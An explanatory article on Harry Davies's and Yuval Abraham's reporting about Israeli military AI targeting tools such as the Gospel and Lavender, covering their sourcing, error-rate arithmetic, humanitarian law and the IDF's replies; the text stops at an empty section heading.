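# Harry Davies's Guardian reporting on the Israeli military's AI targeting and surveillance systems

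## Harry Davies, his reporting partners and the basics of military targeting

Harry Davies is an investigations correspondent at the Guardian, the British newspaper. Since late 2023 he has reported on how Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), uses artificial intelligence and commercial cloud computing to choose targets in Gaza and to monitor Palestinians there and in the West Bank. The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led armed groups attacked southern Israel.

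The stories concern a handful of systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. According to intelligence officers, Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a listed person enters the family home. The IDF calls Lavender a database. Later reports cover a language model trained on intercepted conversations and an archive of phone calls stored on Microsoft's cloud. Anonymous officers supplied most of what the Guardian published about the targeting systems, while leaked company documents support much of the reporting on Microsoft.

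### Earlier investigations

Davies joined the Guardian as a researcher in 2014, according to his International Journalism Festival speaker profile, *Harry Davies*. His recent subjects are surveillance, intelligence and warfare. RCW Literary Agency's *Harry Davies* also lists white-collar crime, offshore finance and lobbying.

In his first large story, in December 2015, Davies reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy working for Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, was using psychological profiles of American voters drawn from Facebook. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had paid people to answer surveys and also collected information about their Facebook friends. Fortune (2015) noted the same day that the vast majority of those friends never gave permission. Kogan disputed the scale and told the Guardian that his surveys had gathered no more than a couple of thousand responses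 for any one client. But that count understates how many people were affected, since each response also gave access to information about the respondent's friends. The Intercept later found five sources who confirmed the collection of friends' data, and it credited the Guardian as the first to report on the firm's work in US elections. The affair became a worldwide scandal only in 2018.

The second investigation came out in May 2024, after the first stories on AI targeting, and laid the groundwork for the 2025 reports. In *Spying, hacking and intimidation*, Davies, McKernan and colleagues described a nine-year Israeli effort to derail the inquiries of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes. They reported that Israeli agencies had intercepted the calls, messages and emails of court officials, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and his predecessor,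 Fatou Bensouda. One of the agencies was Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former Israeli intelligence officers, ICC figures and diplomats. The Israeli prime minister's office called the allegations false and unfounded, and the IDF denied surveilling the court. The judges of the 2025 Press Awards called the series "diligently reported", as quoted in the News Media Association's case study, *Spying, Hacking and Intimidation* (2025).

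### The partners and the reports

Davies's main partner is Yuval Abraham, an Israeli investigative journalist and co-director of the documentary *No Other Land*. Abraham writes for the English-language +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister outlet, Local Call. Four Israeli journalists founded +972 in 2010 and named it after the telephone code for Israel and the Palestinian territories. Its politics are left-wing, and critics hold this against it. A blogger, in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, found an "almost laughable anti-Israel bias" in its front-page headlines. That is a fair reason to ask how the outlet knows what it reports, and for these stories the answer depends on particular officers and documents.

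The division of work changed over time. For the Lavender story, +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported, and both outlets published on the same day. The two articles rest on the same testimony, so they are not independent confirmations. For the August 2025 story on Microsoft, the Guardian contributed its own evidence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, as well as internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained.

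The Guardian's main reports on the subject, with their bylines, are these:

- December 2023: Harry Davies, Bethan McKernan and Dan Sabbagh described the Gospel.
- 3 April 2024: McKernan and Davies (2024), in *‘The machine did it coldly’*, reported the officers' accounts of Lavender.
- 6 April 2024, in print: Davies and McKernan (2024), in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, named Yossi Sariel as the commander of Unit 8200.
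- April 2024: Davies and McKernan, in *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*, compared a Unit 8200 official's recorded talk with an IDF statement.
- January 2025: Davies and Abraham published their first story on Microsoft's closer ties with Israel, according to the Guardian's *‘Data is control’*, an interview with both reporters.
- 6 March 2025: Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, reported on the language model.
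- 6 August 2025: Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, described the archive of phone calls. The Guardian's own headline began "A million calls an hour".
- 15 August 2025: Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, covered the company's inquiry.
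- 25 September 2025: Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that Microsoft had cut off some services.
- 4 June 2026: Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported the end of the inquiry.

### Davies's public remarks

Davies gave his fullest account of the work in that joint interview with the Guardian, at the end of 2025. He said that after 7 October the Israeli military needed far more cloud storage and also wanted technology companies' products for analysing the stored data. He traced the idea to a book Sariel wrote under a pseudonym two years before the attack. In it, Sariel urged militaries to build the kind of relationship with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that they already have with arms makers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

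Davies's broadest argument is that AI lets signals intelligence agencies such as Unit 8200 make sense of material they previously couldn't process. Agencies have long collected more than their staff could handle, and he thinks this backlog restrained mass surveillance. The argument is plausible, but it generalises from close reporting on one agency, and Davies acknowledges that "we still just have glimpses inside the system". He said little about his sources except that the confidential ones have remained confidential. Abraham added that much of the reporting depends on whistleblowers in or near positions of power.

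Davies also spoke to WBUR, an American public radio station, the day after the September 2025 story. In *Microsoft revokes IDF's access to technology it used to store surveillance data* (2025), he discussed how Israel used the data to inform its war in Gaza.

Davies does not appear to have set out a general position on AI policy. The closest he comes is calling for scrutiny of the role technology companies play in the operations of other armed forces, especially the American military. Abraham goes further in the same interview, arguing that AI allowed Israel to achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a campaign with individual targets. Davies did not repeat that claim.

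### From intelligence to a strike

Armed forces divide targeting into phases, and the systems in these stories are used in different ones. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published military doctrines into four phases. Commanders set the goals of the campaign; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces find and strike the target; and analysts assess the result. The phases often overlap or run backwards. Software that nominates people or buildings is used in the second phase. Where's Daddy? is used in the third, because it gives operators the current location of a target they have already chosen.

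The IDF (2024), in a statement last updated in October 2026, describes its rules for approving a strike. An intelligence analyst examines the sources and proposes a target, which an authorised intelligence officer must approve. An operational commander, who belongs to neither group, then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals and weighing legal and humanitarian considerations. The rules also require precautions and an individual estimate of civilian harm before each attack. The Gospel's suggestions come at the very start and point the analyst to objects to look into, but the rules forbid the analyst to rely on them alone. The IDF and the Guardian's sources disagree mainly on whether officers followed these rules in the months after October 2023.

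Both sides agree that none of these tools is an autonomous weapon, which identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts events or recommends an action, and a person formally makes the decision. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, classifies the Israeli tools as decision support because a person decides on and carries out each attack separately.

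An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. How well this safeguard works depends on how well that person checks the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own critical judgement, which can turn the person into a passive approver. They also doubt that the two categories are always separate. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. For the Israeli systems, the important questions are therefore how much time and information the reviewing officer had and whether that officer could realistically say no.

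### Scores and thresholds

A program can learn to rate people from examples. It starts with a list of known militants and data on everyone else, then looks for features that are common among the militants and rare among other people. +972's sources said Lavender's data included photos, phone information, communication patterns and social media connections. Sariel's book says that belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, for example, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating in this type of system.

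Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". It infers this from a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer and had no access to the system. In this method, the training data labels some people as militants but nobody as a civilian. The unlabelled people include both civilians and militants whom the military has not yet identified.

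A little notation shows where this can go wrong. Let *x* be the data on a person. The program can learn P(listed | *x*), the probability that someone with such data is on the list of known militants. What the military wants is P(militant | *x*). If the list were a random sample of all militants, containing a fraction *c* of them, the two would differ only by a constant:

P(listed | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*)

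Ranking people by the first would then rank them correctly by the second. But an intelligence service is more likely to find militants who use phones or talk to people already under surveillance, so the score will partly measure resemblance to those militants. Errors on the list will affect the score in the same way. Human Rights Watch points out that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. A program trained on labels that broad would flag more people of the same kind.

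Officers choose a threshold score, and the system marks everyone above it as a suspected militant. Lowering the threshold flags more real militants but also more civilians, who usually then make up a larger share of the list. In an invented example, a population of one million people includes 30,000 militants. At a high threshold, the program flags 60 per cent of the militants and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. That puts 18,000 militants and 4,850 civilians on the list, so about a fifth of it is wrong. At a lower threshold, it flags 80 per cent of the militants and 2 per cent of everyone else. The list now holds 24,000 militants and 19,400 civilians, so about 45 per cent of it is wrong, even though the program still clears 98 of every 100 civilians. Because civilians far outnumber militants, a small error rate among civilians can fill a large part of the list. An accuracy figure for such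 a system therefore means little without the threshold, the population size and an account of how the results were checked.

### The law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to an attack regardless of the software used beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) names three basic rules for the conduct of hostilities: distinction, proportionality and precautions. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. Israel has not joined that treaty, but the rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

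Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that when in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. A rating system is in tension with that presumption because it assigns every resident some degree of suspicion and leaves officers to decide how much is enough. The rule doesn't prohibit using a score as one piece of evidence, but legal difficulty arises when officers use the score in place of evidence.

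Proportionality concerns harm to civilians near a lawful target. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) gives the customary rule: an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether an attack was lawful. The law requires a judgement about each attack and sets no permitted number of deaths. This makes a civilian casualty allowance, a number of expected deaths that commanders approve in advance for a whole class of target, legally contentious. The IDF says its procedures do not permit strikes by category without an individual assessment.

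Under the rule of precautions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the strike if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm turns out to be excessive. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that a fighter does not become immune from attack by going home, but an attacker who waits for him there must include his family in the expected civilian harm. The attacker must also know that the fighter is inside, and a phone's location is weak evidence of that in a war where people often change numbers and devices.

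## What intelligence officers said about the Gospel and Lavender

The officers' testimony on the Gospel appeared in late 2023, and their testimony on Lavender followed in April 2024. Abraham's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2023, draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. A day later, in *‘The Gospel’*, Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh (2023) combined that testimony with their own interviews, an IDF web page on the system and a claim by Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF.

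### The Gospel

The IDF had announced the Gospel before either article appeared. In a 2 November statement, it said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official promised "minimal damage to non-combatants". Early in the ground offensive, The Times of Israel reported that hundreds of soldiers at the IDF's targets centre, working with AI tools, had found some 1,200 new targets. The intelligence officers later described what the system recommended and how closely people reviewed its results.

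According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), another armed group in Gaza. Senior commanders go into tunnels when a war starts, so the homes left to hit belong mostly to junior men. A former intelligence officer described the work as a "mass assassination factory", the phrase used in the headline, and said the emphasis was on quantity, although a person still looked briefly at each target before an attack. Another source, who had worked in the targets division that the IDF set up in 2019, said "It really is like a factory" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

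Five sources said that the file on a private home includes the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. Commanders could then set a general limit. At "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file estimated five or fewer civilian deaths. A security official who had worked on earlier wars said that a house with that score was not always approved then, and that a senior Hamas commander had to be living there. "To my understanding", he said, the military could now mark the home of any operative. Several of the other sources also spoke from experience of earlier wars, so the article is stronger on how target files work than on how officers used them after 7 October.

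Kochavi told the Israeli news site Ynet that during the 2021 war in Gaza the division's "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day, where the military had at times produced 50 a year. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. While still in office, he had claimed a much smaller increase. Lappin's *IDF Now Identifies as Many Targets in a Month* quotes him saying that a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two, depending on the arena", which is 6 to 12 times faster. The two figures may measure different things, since the larger one compares a few days of war with the slowest years in Gaza.

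A report from the end of the 2021 war also casts doubt on whether 100 a day was a sustained rate. Zitun wrote in *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* that intelligence officials thought they had almost run out of targets there. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in the 11-day war, or 136 a day, so 100 useful new targets a day would have replaced nearly three quarters of them.

In the first 35 days of the 2023 war the IDF struck 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in 2014. Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December. Both the software and a change in policy contributed to the increase. The Gospel could list targets quickly, but commanders decided what kinds of building to include. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power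 targets", which include high-rise blocks and public buildings. Three sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

### Lavender: from known militants to a list

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) and an article by McKernan and Davies, both published on 3 April 2024, reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting systems. All six said that Lavender had played a central role. The IDF denies using AI to identify terrorists.

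In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. Sources who described those wars to the Guardian said that a legal adviser signed off on each case. After 7 October, according to the six, the IDF made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target regardless of rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Most were junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked, and the military turned to Lavender to find them.

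Unit 8200 trained Lavender on data about known Hamas and PIJ operatives. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians, because it was trained on people who communicate as civilians do. McKernan and Davies point out that the accounts lack details of what data the program used and how it reached a score. Abraham takes his examples of suspicious features from Sariel's book, which describes a system of this kind without naming Lavender.

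Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Sources said it sometimes gave high scores to police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's old phone.

Officers did not keep to a fixed cut-off score. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Four of the six officers said that the list at one stage reached 37,000 men. B. said that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that under the broader definitions Lavender began to list civil defence workers and police.

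At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The military then authorised Lavender for general use. After that, the sources said, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone.

For junior targets, officers only had to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks, and they could do this by listening to a voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage, did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of expected civilian casualties followed. McKernan and Davies quote the 20 seconds but leave out the check on the target's sex, so readers could think the remark covers the entire decision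 to bomb, when B. was describing only the decision that the listed man was a legitimate target. A person was still supposed to catch the program's mistakes at this step, but checking the target's sex could not show whether a man was a civilian.

### From the list to a strike

Officers then copied names from the list into tracking programs that followed thousands of people at once. Where's Daddy? is the only one of these programs that Abraham names. In the first two weeks the military entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the military later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative one day because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision, and said that people at high levels did not make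 such decisions.

An alert that a man had come home could be hours old by the time the bomb fell. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m., the air force bombed at 3 a.m., and by then he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers told +972 Magazine that they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not there.

Three officers also said that the military attacked junior men marked by Lavender only with unguided bombs, which usually brought down the whole house. An officer called C. said the reason was cost: "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". One source said this spared junior militants who lived in high-rise blocks, because killing them would have required a more precise and expensive weapon.

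The last step was the casualty allowance. One officer said that in the first weeks the military permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the figure was 15 in the first week, fell to five and later rose again. He said officers found it hard to attack at all when the limit was five, because they could not bomb a house with the whole family in it. The numbers were much higher for senior commanders. A source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

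An allowance limits harm only if the estimate beside it is sound, and the officers described a crude one. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left:

expected civilians = pre-war residents × (1 − share evacuated)

If half the neighbourhood had left, the program counted a house of ten people as a house of five. This may work as an average over many houses, but it fails for individual ones, because some families leave together and others stay and take in relatives. If 80 per cent had left, the program would count two people in the ten-person house even if the family was still there and sheltering ten more. One officer said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

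That account seems to contradict the 2023 article, in which a source said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Both could be true of different periods. The later sources said staff in previous wars had spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house, and that the military largely abandoned this after 7 October.

### How strong the sourcing is

The two articles on Lavender sometimes give the number of officers who made a claim and sometimes cite only "sources". Abraham also identifies five officers by the letters A. to E., so readers can trace many statements to a particular officer.

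| Claim | Officers behind it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the war | Six |
| The list reached as many as 37,000 men | Four |
| Junior targets received only unguided bombs | Three |
| The military bombed a home while the target was elsewhere | Three |
| The allowance was 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant | Two, one for each figure |
| The sample check found 90 per cent accuracy | Unstated number, including B. |
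| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One (B.) |
| Mass bombing of junior militants lasted a week or two | One (E.) |

All six spoke to Abraham, and the Guardian's article on Lavender is based on the same accounts, as The Conversation noted at the time. The Guardian's own interviews cover target selection in earlier wars, so they support the claim that the old procedure was slower and involved lawyers, but they cannot show what happened after 7 October. Fortune could not verify the accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully assess them without access to the IDF's systems.

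The two articles also attribute some quotations differently. In the Guardian, one officer says that "the machine did it coldly", and "another Lavender user" describes the 20 seconds. +972 attributes both statements to B. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* followed the Guardian in presenting two people. Similarly, +972 attributes remarks about expensive bombs and about dropping houses on their occupants to C., while the Guardian attributes them to two officers. In another case, the Guardian combines a complaint about being shouted at for more targets with an order to hit Hamas "no matter what the cost", as if one officer had said both. +972 attributes the first to B. and the second to A.

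Neither article explains the differences, which could come from editing or from an effort to protect the sources. The quotations are nearly identical, so the substance of the testimony does not change. But someone who read only the Guardian would overestimate how many people its most striking quotations came from. B. is the source for the 20 seconds, the coldness of the machine, the lowered threshold and the changing allowance, and much of the public's understanding of Lavender depends on him.

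B. does not seem out to discredit the program. He said that it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He agreed to the interview partly because he thought the bombing would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe in the long run. Another officer defended accepting the machine's errors, arguing that checking every junior target took too much time. Several officers described their own part in attacks that killed civilians, which they had little obvious reason to invent. The six also said that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and places military assets near civilian buildings.

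The testimony conflicts on timing, however. E. said that the massive bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and that the military stopped it mainly to save munitions. Yet the sources date Lavender's general approval to about two weeks into the war, and one said that the whole list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. A. said that the allowance of 20 lasted for most of his service. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants took place before the rules for Lavender were at their loosest. The officers may have seen different parts of the campaign, but it is unclear how long the practice lasted and therefore how much of the destruction Lavender could account for.

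### What the error rate implies

If 10 per cent of a list of 37,000 was wrong, it included 3,700 people who did not belong there. The calculation uses the right kind of percentage, because the staff drew their sample from people the program had already selected. But the sample was small. Neither article gives its exact size, so assume 300. The standard error, which measures how far a random sample is likely to stray from the true figure, is then

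√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.017

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people listed. The range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that the reviewers judged every case correctly and that the list had the same error rate at its peak as on the day of the check.

The second assumption is doubtful, because a lower threshold usually raises the share of civilians on the list. Suppose the staff sampled a list of 20,000 names with 10 per cent errors, and officers later lowered the threshold to add 17,000 names, of which 30 per cent were wrong. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. The accounts do not include the threshold at the time of the sample or the one that produced 37,000 names, so nobody outside the military can make this correction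 with real figures.

The size of the list is a reason for suspicion. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to McKernan and Davies. If 90 per cent of 37,000 entries were correct, Lavender had found about 33,300 militants, more than the whole estimated force. The estimates were rough, and PIJ's fighters would account for some of the excess. The broader definition of an operative probably explains some of it too, because the reviewers tested for "affiliation with Hamas", according to Abraham, and someone can be affiliated with the organisation that governs Gaza without being a fighter. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that a match with broad criteria is weak evidence that a person is a lawful target.

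The 90 per cent figure may also leave out a common kind of mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the military then bombed at home. A reviewer who confirms that the phone's registered owner belongs to Hamas would count that entry as correct, even if someone else is carrying the phone.

None of these numbers is a death count. A man could be on the list without the military ever locating or attacking him, and C. spoke of "another 36,000 waiting" whenever officers dropped a target. Most people killed beside a target were not on the list. Multiplying the allowance by the number of men on the list would not give a death toll either, because the allowance was a maximum for each strike. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 men would be 555,000, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population and about 17 times the 33,000 deaths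 that the Gaza health ministry had reported by April 2024.

United Nations figures are consistent with the claim that the military bombed people at home. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families that had lost more than one member. But the figures do not show how many of these people died in strikes that began with Lavender, and the officers could not have supplied that number. They told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the military had stopped doing its usual checks after strikes on junior targets. The air force reported whether the building had come down, but the officers did not learn how many people had died in it or whether the target was one of them.

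## The Israeli military's replies and the judgement of outside experts and governments

The Guardian published the IDF's first reply to the Lavender story, dated 3 April 2024, in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called some claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani repeated the main points on social media on 7 April, as UPI (2024) reported. The IDF's June 2024 paper on strike approval also discusses Lavender by name.

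Three outside investigations allow a partial check of the reporting. Human Rights Watch published its analysis in September 2024. In December, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) presented the findings of a New York Times team that had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Washington Post published it three days after the Times article, and the NZ Herald reprinted it. Most of the newspapers' sources are also anonymous, and some may have spoken to Abraham too. But the Times team interviewed far too many people for its findings to depend on the same six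 officers.

### "Simply a database"

The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the entries were not confirmed operatives it could attack. Shoshani compared it to databases in other militaries. UPI could not see what distinction he was drawing, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The distinction is real, though, if an analyst confirms each entry before anyone acts on it.

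The IDF's denial covers only the use of AI to identify people. Two months before the Lavender story, the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by former IDF legal adviser Tal Mimran and colleagues, reported that IDF officials had acknowledged using AI for targeting support. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at the US military academy at West Point, accepted in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that +972 was right about the IDF's use of the Gospel.

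The strongest public evidence against the denial is a lecture given at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023, before the war. The speaker, whom reports name only as "Colonel Yoav", was the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. Davies and McKernan compared the IDF's statement with a video of the talk, in which he spoke of "data science magic powder" that helped to find Hamas targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reports his description of the method. He said the unit takes a known group, works out its members' close personal connections, calculates relevant features, and then they "rank results and determine thresholds". The officers later described Lavender in the same terms, as a score with a cut-off. According to Human Rights Watch, Yoav called the tool a way of "finding new terrorists" and said the military first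 used it in Gaza in 2021.

Unit 8200 had therefore built software to predict who was a militant, and had used it in a war. But the lecture doesn't establish whether this tool was Lavender. It was also given eight months before October 2023, so it can't show what threshold officers later chose in Gaza or how carefully they checked the results. Part of the IDF's denial could still be accurate if "identifies" means making a final decision that someone is a lawful target, since software that only suggests names doesn't do that. The IDF's claim that no system tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist is much harder to reconcile with a tool that ranks people by likelihood, unless the military had stopped using it by 2024.

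Yoav said digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day operation in 2021, or 20 a day, whereas Kochavi claimed 100 a day. Yoav may have been counting only the targets his own unit found.

Three people told Dwoskin that Lavender, which dates from 2020, gave each person a score. The features listed in Sariel's book could raise the score, as could being named in Hamas files, which fills a gap in the earlier testimony. But the 16 soldiers and officials who discussed such records with Kingsley's team described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is closer to the IDF's version. Both descriptions could be right if a program calculates the scores and stores them in a database, since many officers would see only the database.

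### Who checked the names

The IDF's statement and Shoshani both responded to the testimony about hasty checks by citing the approval rules, which require analysts to examine each target independently. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, pointed out in Opinio Juris that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks.

Both newspapers found that practice varied, and at least eight officers told Kingsley's team that the amount of checking differed between units. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

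Dwoskin reported, citing two people, that analysts used to need two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

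Each of the last two claims has a single source, but the check on the target's sex matches what Abraham's officers described. The newspapers' evidence supports the testimony that some officers accepted Lavender's choices with almost no checking. It also suggests that the practice varied more than Abraham reported. In his account, a general authorisation freed officers from looking at the raw intelligence.

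The IDF's assurance about superiors depends on their being able to tell where a name came from. The NZ Herald reprint quotes a former senior official who said that reports to commanders treated findings from algorithms and from people "as the same", and doubted that even those preparing the reports knew the difference. The official seems to have been describing the years before the war. If reports were still written this way during the war, a superior would have had trouble knowing which analysts to overrule.

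### Casualty limits and unguided bombs

The IDF said that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually, not by category. But Kingsley reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The military has four risk levels for strikes, which allow zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths, and the highest level became standard that day. The reporters verified the orders they described with officers who knew the contents.

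This confirms the higher of the two figures that Abraham's officers gave and shows when it applied. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. The standard limit of 20 for these militants had therefore lasted 29 days. A. remembered it lasting for most of his service, which could be true if he served mainly in those weeks. The Times's account does not include the temporary limit of five that B. recalled. Dwoskin gives a figure of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony.

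A ceiling does not strictly contradict the IDF's claim, because an officer can estimate the harm from each strike and compare it with the ceiling. But if officers treat 20 deaths as acceptable for a lookout as well as for a commander, they skip the weighing that proportionality requires. Schmitt saw a similar danger in an 8 October order that allowed strikes to endanger a total of 500 civilians a day. He told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read the number as a quota. The leadership removed the daily limit two days later.

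In December the IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. In April it had told the Guardian that its "legal practice and policy" did not change during the war. The two statements are compatible because the April one was about who counts as a lawful target.

The formula for estimating how many people were in a building is unusually well supported. Seventeen soldiers and officials described it to Kingsley's team. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of the residents had left each one. Human Rights Watch separately found data for 620 blocks in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, where the military had apparently left it by mistake. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. This evidence does not rely on an anonymous account, but Human Rights Watch could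 not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

One strike shows how far off the formula could be. On 16 November 2023 the IDF tried to destroy a tunnel on the edge of Gaza City and hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. If 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have put about three people there. A soldier told Dwoskin that one version of the software showed a green light when occupancy was 25 per cent or less, so a block that once had 40 residents could get a green light with ten people still inside. A commander could then decide whether to bomb.

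The IDF did not deny using unguided bombs. It called them standard weaponry in developed militaries and said that aircraft systems calculate a release point to keep them accurate. It added that the "clear majority" of its munitions were precision-guided. The IDF was describing the whole campaign and C. was talking only about junior militants, so both accounts can be true. Two officers gave Kingsley's team a different reason from C.'s for the use of unguided bombs. They said heavy use of one-ton bombs had left the air force short of guidance kits by November.

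Precision guidance does little to protect people in the same house as the target. On 10 October 2023, a precision-guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander, and 20 of his relatives. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute explains that a precise weapon is likely to hit its intended target, not that it will hit only that target.

### The experts' dispute

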